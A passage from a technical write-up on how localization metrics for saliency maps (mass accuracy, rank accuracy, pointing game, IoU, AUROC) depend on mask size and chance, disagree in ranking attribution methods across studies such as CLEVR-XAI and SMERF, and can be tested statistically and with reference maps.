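Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger models produce better-localized saliency maps. They trained or fine-tuned eleven models, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 302.8 million, and applied five attribution methods to each. They used chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), chest X-rays with COVID-19 infections, and photographs of pets. The masks cover on average 1.4% of the image for pneumothorax, 18.1% for COVID-19 and 29.7% for pets. The pneumothorax average is the 709-pixel mask from the example above.

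The scores cover 200 random test images for each of three training runs per model. The table lists rank accuracies averaged over the eleven models, along with the chance level for each dataset's average mask. The last two rows apply two possible corrections to the mean score, s.

| | Pneumothorax | COVID-19 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Permutation | 0.015 | 0.316 | 0.322 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.374 |
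| GradientSHAP | 0.024 | 0.217 | 0.345 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.026 | 0.219 | 0.347 |
| Gradient | 0.023 | 0.282 | 0.343 |
| Mean of the five methods (s) | 0.021 | 0.258 | 0.346 |
| Chance (p) | 0.014 | 0.181 | 0.297 |
| (s − p)/(1 − p) | 0.007 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| s/p | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

(Feature Permutation swaps one 16×16-pixel patch at a time between images and records how much the model's performance changes.)

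Cedro and Chlebus report that the pet photographs gave the highest scores. Their raw scores were highest, but a random map would also have scored highest on these photographs. As a fraction of the possible improvement over chance, the COVID-19 scores are better on average. Cedro and Chlebus later chose the pet photographs for their sanity checks because they had found localization to be best there.

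They describe the pneumothorax scores as near zero and suggest that the models may rely on cues outside the annotated regions. They also mention the small masks as a possible cause, but don't give a chance level for rank accuracy. The scores are poor, but chance is also near zero, and three of the five methods exceed it by more than half. Coarse maps cannot fully explain the low scores either. A Grad-CAM map that always highlighted the best cell would score around 0.4, but the actual average was 0.016.

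A method can score above p without finding the disease, because p is the chance level for a mask that could be anywhere. If the lungs filled a third of each X-ray and contained every annotated region, a map that ranked random lung pixels above everything else would score three times p. That would be 0.04 on pneumothorax and 0.54 on COVID-19, higher than any of the study's results. The baseline that always points at the centre of a photograph also relies on masks tending to be in similar places. Scoring each map against another image's mask gives a stricter chance level, because it keeps the typical locations of maps and masks but breaks the link between each map and its own mask.

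For a shuffled map with both signs, the positive half of Dual-Polarity Precision averages p and the negative half 1 − p, so chance is 0.5 for any mask. A map with only positive values scores half its mass accuracy, so chance is p/2. On the pets, chance for such a map is 0.149 and Grad-CAM scores from 0.155 to 0.225, so its lowest scores, from the two vision transformers, are only marginally better than a random map's. Cedro and Chlebus instead give 0 as the baseline for positive-only maps and conclude that Grad-CAM clearly exceeds it.

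The main comparison is more reliable because models tested on the same images have the same chance level. Across both metrics, the largest model in a family ranked first with a statistically significant difference in only 11 of 90 tests of model size. In another 31 tests with significant differences, smaller models matched or beat it, and the remaining 48 tests found no significant difference. Pretraining had no consistent effect either, with 15 significant results in its favour, 15 against and 30 tests showing no significant difference.

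However, 30 of the 90 size comparisons use the pneumothorax images, on which every model scores so close to chance that a better one would be hard to distinguish. These 30 comparisons are therefore weak evidence that size makes no difference.

### Corrections for mask size

The most common correction rescales a score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect map stays at 1:

corrected score = (s − p)/(1 − p)

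Another correction divides the score by p, which expresses it as a multiple of the chance level. The weighted version of Kohlbrenner and colleagues' attribution localization works this way. Neither correction can change the order of maps A, B and C, because all three have the same mask. For rank accuracy, the first correction gives maps A, B and C scores of 0, 0.89 and 0.56, and the second gives 1, 9 and 6.

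The difference between the corrections appears when the image size changes. Suppose each map gains a margin of 900 pixels with zero relevance, so N = 1,000 and p = 0.01. The mass accuracies stay the same, but the corrected scores change.

| Map | Mass accuracy | (s − p)/(1 − p), original | With margin | s/p, original | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.522 | 5.3 | 52.6 |
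| B | 0.381 | 0.312 | 0.375 | 3.8 | 38.1 |
| C | 0.366 | 0.295 | 0.359 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

A small increase is reasonable, since the maps correctly ignored the extra pixels. A tenfold increase for adding an empty border is not.

Dividing by p is particularly unstable for tiny masks. If a mask has 10 pixels in a 224×224 image, one chance hit among the top 10 pixels gives a rank accuracy of 0.1 and a ratio of about 500. The ratio also has a maximum of 1/p, which is 71 for a 1.4% mask but only 3.3 for a 30% mask, so small masks dominate any average. By this measure, the pneumothorax dataset had the best maps of the three, although about 98% of their top-ranked pixels missed the mask.

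The first correction is safer but has two problems. A map that misses the mask completely scores −p/(1 − p), which is −0.43 for a 30% mask and −0.014 for a 1.4% mask, so the same failure lowers the score more on a large mask. The correction also assumes that a map can score 1, which coarse maps cannot do on small masks. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with the method's own limit would remove that penalty but hide a weakness of the method.

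Neither correction makes mass accuracy independent of mask size. In each of the three maps in the table, average relevance is ten times as high inside the mask as outside. The middle map has the same contrast and area fraction as map A.

| Area fraction | Mass accuracy | (s − p)/(1 − p) | s/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.124 | 0.112 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 0.526 | 0.474 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 0.811 | 0.730 | 2.7 |

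The first correction still favours large masks, and division by p favours small ones. Reporting the contrast would give 10 in each row. But contrast is infinite for a map with no relevance outside the mask, and the blank margin would raise map A's contrast from 10 to 110. No single formula is unaffected by both kinds of change, so the choice of formula depends on whether misplaced relevance is likely to grow with the background or stay about the same.

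### Normalized scores in xaitimesynth

Baer's package for planted signals in time series offers the first correction as an option for the area under the precision-recall curve. It also rescales AUROC to (AUROC − 0.5)/0.5, so that chance is 0 and a fully reversed ranking scores −1. The functions for mass accuracy, rank accuracy and the pointing game have no such option, so users must correct those scores themselves.

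Normalization fixes the two ends of the scale, but scores between them can still depend on the area fraction p, although Baer writes that it removes the effect of prevalence (another name for p). The package also draws the precision-recall curve with straight lines, which give a map with the same value everywhere an area of (1 + p)/2. That normalizes to 0.5 for every mask instead of 0, the lower end of the scale.

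Maps A, B and C get normalized areas of 0.55, 0.95 and 0.80. With scikit-learn's version of average precision, the same correction gives them 0.10, 0.90 and 0.60, and gives the constant map 0. Map A so appears little better than the constant map with scikit-learn's version, though it appears more than halfway to perfect with the other.

xaitimesynth also includes a score called Normalized Attribution Correspondence. It subtracts the map's mean from every value, divides by the standard deviation and averages the result over the mask. Chance is 0 for any mask, and the small maps score 0.79, 1.85 and 1.86. However, the highest possible score is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1.5 for a 30% mask, 3 for a 10% mask and 8.4 for a 1.4% mask. xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* gives −3 to +3 as the typical range for reasonable maps, but a very good map of a small signal would exceed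 it. Dividing by the maximum gives the ordinary correlation between the map and the mask, which always lies between −1 and 1.

### Averages over mixed sizes

An average over masks of many sizes can hide all of these effects. Grad-CAM's median rank accuracy over all simple CLEVR-XAI questions was 0.01, below the chance level for an average target, while its median on large targets was 0.58. From the overall mean of 0.17 alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that Grad-CAM usually does a little better than chance.

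The mix of mask sizes can also decide which method ranks higher. Suppose one method has a rank accuracy of 0.6 on every mask, while a coarser method has 0.2 on small masks and 0.8 on large ones. The coarser method averages 0.5 and ranks lower if half of the masks are large, but averages 0.68 and ranks higher if 80% are large. Subtracting chance wouldn't reveal this, because both methods have the same chance level on each image.

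Reporting scores separately for each range of mask sizes does reveal it, as Aksoy's comparison of small and large skin lesions showed. The ranges should be narrow enough that p varies little within them. The pneumothorax masks have a mean size of 709 pixels and a standard deviation of 798, so even a dataset of "small" masks can mix very different chance levels and limits. But narrow ranges contain fewer images, so small differences within them may be noise.

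Reporting scores separately by mask size can mislead if the size ranges also differ in other ways, as in CLEVR-XAI, where the large targets are also fully visible. These scores are better for comparing methods on the same images than for claiming that any one method works better on large signals. When a single number is necessary, correcting each image with its own p before averaging is more accurate than correcting the overall mean, because a few large masks can raise the average p well above the p of a typical image.

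## How the choice of metric reorders attribution methods

The three small maps have now been through every kind of metric, and each of them comes first on at least one.

| Metric | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C, then B |
| Mass accuracy | 0.526 | 0.381 | 0.366 | A, B, C |
| Rank accuracy | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.600 | B, C, A |
| AUROC | 0.505 | 0.989 | 0.600 | B, C, A |
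| Average precision (scikit-learn) | 0.190 | 0.909 | 0.640 | B, C, A |
| IoU at half of the maximum | 0.100 | 0.323 | 0.500 | C, B, A |

Mass accuracy and IoU rank the maps in opposite orders. The threshold, normalization and mask size can also change the ranking, but only the metric differs in this table.

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is the number of pairs of maps ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Mass accuracy and rank accuracy order only one of the three pairs the same way, with B above C, so their tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. Mass accuracy and IoU produce reversed rankings, so their tau is −1.

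These maps were invented to make metrics disagree, so they say nothing about how often real methods change places.

### Mass and rank accuracy on CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues score eleven methods by both mass and rank accuracy, which gives 55 pairs of methods to compare. Some methods have equal scores, so the comparison needs tau-b, a version of tau that corrects for ties:

tau-b = (same − reversed) / √((55 − t₁)(55 − t₂))

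Here t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of pairs that tie on each metric. For the target object in simple questions, 49 pairs have the same order on both metrics, 2 are reversed, 3 tie on mass and 1 ties on rank. This gives 47/√(52 × 54) = 0.89. The table shows the same calculation for the other masks, using the published means given to two decimal places.

| Questions | Mask | Same order | Reversed | Tied | Tau-b |
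|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Target object | 49 | 2 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Simple | Target object, large targets only | 42 | 8 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Simple | All objects | 42 | 11 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Complex | Unique | 51 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Complex | Unique First-non-empty | 53 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Complex | Union | 48 | 4 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Complex | All objects | 45 | 9 | 1 | 0.66 |

Arras and colleagues write that the order of the methods "remains largely consistent across the two accuracy metrics". They say this about the first row, where it is clearly right. The only reversals there are that SmoothGrad beats Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM on mass but loses to both on rank. The statement fits less well when the mask covers all the objects in the scene:

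| Method | Mass accuracy | Position | Rank accuracy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 | 1 | 0.72 | 3 |
| LRP | 0.96 | 2 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.90 | 3 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 4= | 0.49 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.73 | 4= | 0.34 | 8 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.72 | 6= | 0.48 | 5 |
| VarGrad | 0.72 | 6= | 0.29 | 10 |
| Gradient | 0.66 | 8 | 0.36 | 7 |
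| Gradient×Input | 0.56 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 10 | 0.39 | 6 |
| Deconvnet | 0.29 | 11 | 0.23 | 11 |

LRP and Excitation Backprop are in the top three on both metrics, here and in the two other comparisons on simple questions. Deconvnet is always near the bottom. The order changes mostly in the middle, where SmoothGrad drops four places and Grad-CAM climbs four when the metric changes from mass to rank.

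Rank accuracy causes most of the disagreement between the orderings of methods. Expanding the mask from the target to all objects changes the order by rank accuracy (tau-b 0.62 between the two masks) much more than the order by mass accuracy (0.86).

A calculation with average mask sizes suggests why. Suppose a map ranks the target's 428 pixels first and everything else at random. Its mass accuracy against the 2,654-pixel mask of all objects could be 1. But its top 2,654 pixels would include 2,226 chosen at random from the rest of the image, and only about 14% of those would lie on other objects. Its rank accuracy would therefore be about 0.28, close to the scores of VarGrad and SmoothGrad.

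A low rank accuracy on this mask is weak evidence against a method, because the score penalizes a map for leaving the other objects unmarked even though the question concerns only one. LRP and Excitation Backprop score well because they rank the other objects above the background, which may be correct if the model has to examine several objects to find the right one. Mass accuracy is better for checking that relevance stays off the background.

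The two metrics also don't score exactly the same maps, because Arras and colleagues tuned the pooling rule separately for each metric. For Grad-CAM, they also used a different layer for each metric. The tau-b values therefore reflect differences in tuning as well as in the metrics, and could be higher or lower with fixed settings.

Even with one metric, the order can depend on whether scores are summarized by mean or median. On large targets, the plain gradient has the fourth-highest mean mass accuracy (0.82) but the second-highest median (0.93, behind LRP's 0.94). Guided Grad-CAM drops from third by mean (0.83) to eighth by median (0.86). The gradient usually does very well but sometimes fails badly, while Guided Grad-CAM is more consistent, so a user who sees one map at a time might reasonably prefer either.

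### Two scores for planted reasoning

Kim and colleagues compare a mass score with IoU in a setting where the relevant object changes from image to image. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses 64×64-pixel images with up to three white objects on black: a letter (A or B), a 10×10 box and a 4×4 box. They train a network on each of seven labelling rules. In a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. In a complex one, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

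Their main score, the attribution focus level, is the share of all relevance that falls on a given object, which is the same as mass accuracy. They compute it once for the objects the model uses (primary focus) and once for the other objects (secondary focus). For IoU, they blur the map and select as many top pixels as the relevant object contains. Apart from the blur, this is rank accuracy r on a different scale, since IoU = r/(2 − r).

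Both scores support the main conclusion that most of the 15 methods and variants do reasonably well on simple rules (the exceptions are the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backprop) and that all of them do worse on complex rules. But the scores show different errors. As more objects appear in an image, primary focus falls and secondary focus rises, even when the rule is simple and the extra objects have no effect on the label. IoU barely changes. On complex rules, IoU with the relevant objects falls while IoU with the irrelevant ones stays low, so it is hard to tell where the methods assign relevance instead.

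Kim and colleagues distrust IoU because it can miss high relevance on an irrelevant object. They illustrate this with an invented map in which a relevant object of 247 pixels has a relevance of 1 per pixel, an irrelevant object has 0.8, and the background has 0.001. The primary focus is 0.75 and the secondary focus is 0.24. The top 247 pixels are exactly the relevant object, so its IoU is 1 and the irrelevant object's is 0, although the irrelevant object would look almost as bright.

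In the same example, making the irrelevant object slightly brighter can sharply lower the IoU. Judging by the focus scores, this object has about 100 pixels. When their relevance is 0.999, the IoU with the relevant object is still 1. At 1.01, they move to the top of the ranking and the IoU drops to 147/347 = 0.42, while primary focus only falls from 0.704 to 0.702.

Mass, however, is sensitive to faint background relevance on the same map. Raising the background from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the primary focus from 0.75 to 0.35, while the IoU remains 1. The map would now fail Kim and colleagues' standard of a primary focus above 0.5, although the relevant object is still ten times as bright as the background. In their experiment with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects, focus scores were lower for every kind of rule, and some of that loss may come from faint relevance spread over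 many background pixels.

They also object that IoU depends heavily on how many pixels the experimenter selects. That is a good argument against arbitrary cutoffs, but it is weaker here because they select as many pixels as the object contains. Their use of 0.5 to separate good from bad on both scores is harder to defend, because a focus of 0.5 means that half of the relevance is on the object, whereas an IoU of 0.5 at this cutoff requires two-thirds of the top pixels to be on it.

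For rules with several objects, the focus scores seem more useful because they show how relevance is divided between the objects. Reporting IoU as well could show whether a low focus score comes from a competing object or only from a faint background.

### Photographs, transformers and convolutional networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained image classifiers. One classifier is a convolutional network, ResNet-50. The others are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them, or hybrids of the two designs. The test images are 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, which supplies outlines of the objects. These objects were not planted, so a classifier may rely on their surroundings.

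The evaluation uses a box around the object for the pointing game and the object's exact outline for mass accuracy. The table covers three of the methods.

| Classifier | Pointing: SmoothGrad | Pointing: VarGrad | Pointing: Grad-CAM | Mass: SmoothGrad | Mass: VarGrad | Mass: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
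| Swin-B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point hits about six times in ten. The outlines cover only 18%. Where Grad-CAM scores perfectly on pointing, its mass scores are between 0.51 and 0.60, so 40% to 49% of its relevance lies off the object.

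Using the outline instead of the box makes Grad-CAM's maps look much less precise, but it has little effect on whether Grad-CAM or VarGrad comes out ahead. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artifact of the box, because VarGrad ties with it or beats it on five of the eight classifiers when they use the outline. But VarGrad already does so on four of the eight in the pointing game. The comparison changes only for MobileViT, from a win for Grad-CAM to a tie.

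The clearer reversal is between SmoothGrad and VarGrad. SmoothGrad scores higher in the pointing game on six of the eight classifiers, though sometimes by only 0.02, while VarGrad scores higher in mass accuracy on seven and ties on the eighth. Both methods start from the same noisy gradients, but VarGrad computes their variance, which involves squaring, and squaring tends to raise mass accuracy. VarGrad's advantage may therefore partly reflect the scale of its values.

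Six methods have both scores on every classifier. Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings ranges from 0.92 on ResNet-50 to 0.23 on MobileViT. Six methods give only 15 pairs, so one or two small score differences can change tau-b considerably. The experiment also changes the region along with the metric, so the disagreement could come from either. Running the pointing game on the outlines as well would separate the two effects.

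The ranking of attribution methods depends on the classifier at least as much as on the metric, so a ranking from one network may not hold on another, whichever metric is used. Nishankar and colleagues rank the methods by pointing accuracy on each classifier and find an average rank correlation of 0.35 between classifiers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM is joint first on ResNet-50 but scores below chance on EfficientViT-B2, whose form of attention spreads information across the whole image.

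### The best map for each metric

Some disagreement between metrics is unavoidable because they score expressions of uncertainty differently. Suppose a method can determine only the probability q_i that each pixel i lies in the mask, not the signal's exact location. The map with the highest expected score then depends on the metric.

If a map's values R_i are non-negative and scaled to add up to 1, its expected mass accuracy is the sum of R_i · q_i, a weighted average of the probabilities q_i. This average can't exceed the largest q_i, so the best map puts all the relevance on the pixel with the highest q_i. The same map is best for the pointing game.

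For rank accuracy with a mask of known size K, the expected score is the sum of q over the top K pixels, divided by K. A map maximizes this score if it ranks the K pixels most likely to be in the mask above the rest, and the order among those K doesn't matter. If K can vary, the best map for one size may not be the best for another, and the order of the remaining pixels also matters.

Maximizing expected AUROC requires ordering all the pixels, even when the mask size is fixed. Ranking pixel i above pixel j earns a point if i is in the mask and j is not, and the reverse ranking earns a point in the opposite case. If q_i is the probability that pixel i is in the mask, the probabilities of these two events differ by q_i − q_j, because the cases where both pixels are in the mask cancel out. Ranking the more probable pixel higher is therefore best for every pair, and sorting by q does this for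 all pairs at once.

This example shows how far the scores can diverge. A 100-pixel image contains a 10-pixel signal in one of three separate places, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Four maps represent these probabilities in different ways. The last column gives the ordinary correlation between each map and the mask.

| Map | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
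| One pixel in the likeliest place | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| The whole of the likeliest place | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| All three places, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| All three places, at 1, 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

(These are expected scores, with partial credit for ties.)

The third map is the most informative to look at because its values are the probabilities themselves, yet it has the lowest mass accuracy. The fourth keeps the same order but greatly exaggerates the differences between values. It nearly matches the best possible mass accuracy and keeps the best AUROC, so mass and rank scores conflict less than they first appear to. But it does worse on correlation, which is highest when values are proportional to q, and a viewer would see only one of the three places.

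A method that could locate the signal with certainty could score perfectly on all four metrics by assigning the same value to every signal pixel and zero elsewhere. But the metrics rank imperfect maps differently.

Attribution methods aren't designed to predict a mask, so their values aren't probabilities, but the argument still helps explain the results on CLEVR-XAI. LRP and Excitation Backprop do well on both the rank and mass scores because they concentrate their relevance and order pixels accurately even far down the ranking. SmoothGrad concentrates its relevance in the right area but orders the remaining pixels poorly. Grad-CAM's broad, smooth maps contain some information about the order but spread the relevance too evenly for a high mass score.

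### What eye-tracking research found

Researchers who predict where people look in photographs met this problem earlier. Their maps are forecasts of human gaze, so a probability for each pixel is exactly what they should contain. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* works out the best map for each common metric when the true distribution of gaze is known:

- For AUROC, any map that puts the pixels in order of probability is best.
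- For a variant of AUROC that corrects for people's tendency to look at the centre, each probability has to be divided by how often people look at that position in general.
- For Normalized Scanpath Saliency (NSS), the average number of standard deviations by which looked-at pixels exceed the map's mean, the best map is the distribution itself.
- For the correlation with a blurred map of gaze, it is approximately the distribution with the same blur.

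NSS uses the same formula as the Normalized Attribution Correspondence score in xaitimesynth, but with the points people looked at instead of mask pixels. The proof also applies to masks of fixed size, which is why the map with values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has the best correlation in the example above.

The paper also tests the theory on simulated data, drawing 1,000 sets of 100 gaze points from an invented distribution and scoring five kinds of map on seven metrics. On every metric, the map derived for that metric does best, even though all five are based on the same distribution.

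*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* uses real data to compare a map of one person's gaze with a map that simply favours the centre of every image.

| Metric | One person's gaze | Centre | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.78 | One person |
| NSS | 1.65 | 0.92 | One person |
| Correlation | 0.53 | 0.38 | One person |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 3.48 | 3.72 | One person |
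| Similarity (the overlap of the two distributions) | 0.38 | 0.45 | Centre |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 6.19 | 1.24 | Centre |

KL divergence heavily penalizes a map that gives almost no probability to a place where people looked. A map made from one person's gaze has many such gaps, so it does worse than a uniform map, which scores 2.09. None of the scores is wrong, because one person's gaze is informative about where people look but a very poor estimate of where they never look.

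*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* makes rankings consistent across metrics by comparing models instead of maps. Each model provides one probability distribution, and the benchmark derives a suitable map from it for each metric. This approach would be hard to apply to attribution methods, because most of them don't produce a probability distribution.

The separate pooling rules in CLEVR-XAI are roughly equivalent to tuning a map to each metric, except that Arras and colleagues chose the rules with access to the masks. Such tuning also means that the scores no longer describe a single map that a user would see. If the aim is to evaluate the map as people will use it, every metric should be applied to the same version.

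### Telling a reordering from noise

Switching metrics reverses the order of two methods only if each method is clearly better than the other on one of the metrics. On the target objects in CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients beats Guided Backprop on mass (0.71 to 0.58) but ties with it on rank (0.53 each), so switching between these metrics changes the size of the gap but does not reverse the order.

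The natural way to test whether two methods differ is to take the difference between their scores on each image and average these differences. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of images. This test is usually more sensitive than one that treats the two sets of scores as independent, because an image that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

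SmoothGrad leads Guided Backprop by 0.02 on mass (0.60 to 0.58) but trails it by 0.04 on rank (0.49 to 0.53). The published standard deviations for mass are 0.33 and 0.20. If the two methods' scores were uncorrelated, the per-image differences would have a standard deviation of √(0.33² + 0.20²) = 0.39. With 200 images, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.027, which is larger than the 0.02 lead.

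CLEVR-XAI has almost 40,000 simple questions, but about four share each image, so they may not be independent. Using the 10,000 images as the sample size gives cautious standard errors of 0.004 for mass and 0.002 for rank. Both differences are several times larger than their standard errors, so this small reversal is very unlikely to be due to which images were sampled.

Only images where one method hits and the other misses matter when comparing two methods on the pointing game. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only the first method hits on 60 and only the second hits on 40, so the first leads by two percentage points. McNemar's test compares the 60 with the 40 and gives a difference of (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2 standard errors, just enough for significance at the usual 5% level. If both methods hit on another 850 images, treating the two accuracies as independent would give only 1.5 standard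 errors.

To see how secure a whole ranking is, a researcher can bootstrap it:

1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average every method's scores over this sample, using the same images for all methods and metrics. If an image has several questions, keep them together.
3. Rank the methods on each metric and compute tau-b between the metrics.
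4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each method's ranks and of the tau-b values.

A low tau-b between two metrics can come from noise alone. If five methods are almost equal, their order will change from one set of images to another even when the metric stays the same. A useful baseline is the tau-b between a single metric's rankings on two random halves of the images. Two metrics disagree meaningfully only if the tau-b between them is clearly lower than this baseline.

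Sampling more images cannot show whether a ranking of methods would hold for a different model. Arras and colleagues use one trained network, so their very small standard errors apply only to that network. Nishankar and colleagues compare methods across models by treating each of their eight classifiers as one observation. They rank eleven methods on each classifier, then use a Friedman test to check whether the methods' average ranks differ more than expected by chance. They find such a difference for the pointing game.

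With eight classifiers, the follow-up Nemenyi test can detect only large differences between methods. Two methods' average ranks, on a scale from 1 to 11, must differ by at least 5.34 to count as different. SmoothGrad has the best average rank in the pointing game, at 2.94, but it differs significantly only from the plain gradient and Gradient×Input. Nishankar and colleagues rightly treat the smaller differences as descriptive. The required gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of classifiers, so halving it would take 32 classifiers.

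All 33 of their pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 end in an even digit. This would be extremely unlikely with the 1,000 images the paper describes, but it would always happen with 50, because each image would then change the score by 0.02. If these columns do come from 50 images, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04, and SmoothGrad's leads of 0.02 to 0.04 over VarGrad on these three classifiers mean very little.

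Eleven methods make 55 pairs, so if all the methods were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce two or three false differences on average. A correction for multiple tests, such as Holm's, prevents most of these. In a very large dataset, differences too small to matter become statistically significant. Choosing the smallest difference of interest in advance, such as 0.02, deals with this.

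Methods that a statistical test cannot distinguish should share a position in the table, even if their averages differ in the second decimal place. These groups can overlap, since the first method may be indistinguishable from the second, and the second from the third, while the first is clearly better than the third. The table can show this by giving indistinguishable methods a common letter, so the three would be marked a, ab and b.

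## Tests of the metrics themselves

When two metrics rank the same attribution methods differently, researchers have to test the metrics to learn which ranking to trust, because scoring more images won't settle it. They can score maps whose quality they already know, alter the image or the model to see how the score changes, or compare the score with other evidence about the map.

### Reference maps of known quality

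Positions matter for some of these maps, so the 100-pixel example is now a 10×10 grid, with the signal in rows 3 and 4 and columns 3 to 7. Seven reference maps cover a range of successes and failures:

- **The mask itself:** 1 on the signal and 0 elsewhere.
- **One correct pixel:** 1 on a single signal pixel and 0 elsewhere.
- **Shifted mask:** the mask moved one column to the right, so that eight of its ten pixels are still on the signal.
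- **Noisy mask:** 1 on the signal and a random value between 0 and 0.2 elsewhere.
- **Edge detector:** 1 wherever the brightness changes. On a plain background, this marks the signal and the 18 pixels around it.
- **Centred blob:** a 4×4 square in the middle of the image, with four pixels on the signal.
- **Random map:** a random value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.

| Map | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU at half of the maximum | AUROC |
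|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mask itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One correct pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Shifted mask | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Noisy mask | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge detector | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Centred blob | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Random map | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

(Ties get partial credit, and the scores for the noisy and random maps are averages.)

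The metrics differ most on the map that marks a single correct pixel. All of its relevance is in the mask, so its mass accuracy is 1 and it scores a hit in the pointing game. It selects one of the ten signal pixels, so its IoU is 0.1. The marked pixel ranks above all 90 outside pixels and the other nine signal pixels tie with them, so its AUROC is (90 + 9 × 45)/900 = 0.55.

The right score depends on what the map is for. Someone checking whether a network uses the timestamp on an X-ray needs the map to highlight only some part of the timestamp, so a perfect score is reasonable. Someone who wants to cut the signal out of the image needs the map to cover all of it, so a score of 0.1 is more useful.

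It helps to write down the desired order of the reference maps before computing any scores. Every metric in the table gives the mask the highest score and the random map the lowest, so only the maps in between can help decide between metrics. If the aim is to find any part of the signal, a single correct pixel should score higher than the blob and the edge detector, and it does so only under the pointing game and mass accuracy. If the aim is to outline the signal, the edge detector should score higher than the single pixel, which it doesn't under those two metrics.

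The edge detector is worth including because its output can be mistaken for an explanation. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes an earlier finding that maps from networks with randomized weights still outlined the object and looked as convincing as maps from the intact networks. In the table, the edge detector has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it doesn't use the model at all.

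No metric that compares only a map and a mask can detect this problem, but adding a second object of the same size elsewhere in the grid can expose it. The detector then outlines both objects, and its AUROC falls to 0.74 and its mass accuracy to 0.18.

### Changing one property at a time

Scoring a series of steadily worse maps reveals more about a metric than scoring a single bad map. In research on human gaze, *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* varies the spread, location and relative weight of a predicted map one at a time and plots eight metrics against each property, marking the true setting and the chance level.

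In the same test on the toy mask, moving the mask down by one row halves mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Moving it any further reduces both to 0, while the earth mover's distance keeps growing.

A series of blurred maps is also useful. According to *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric* (2017), a blurred version of the true gaze map can get an AUROC-type score about as high as the true map's, or higher. No blurred map can score higher than a planted mask, because the mask already has an AUROC of 1. But a light blur would barely lower AUROC, whereas mass accuracy would fall.

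In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use a real attribution method to produce a graded series of saliency maps. Integrated Gradients gives no relevance to a pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline, so if the baseline is the image without the signal, all the relevance must fall on the signal. Geiger and colleagues built synthetic data for which this ideal baseline is known, then moved the baseline step by step towards a black image. The share of relevance outside the mask rose gradually, as a good metric should.

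However, the perfect score at the start of the series comes from the baseline. Pixels outside the mask don't differ from the baseline, so even a network with random weights would get no relevance there. The series shows that mass accuracy responds to misplaced relevance, but not that a high-scoring map describes the model.

### Swapping in the wrong mask

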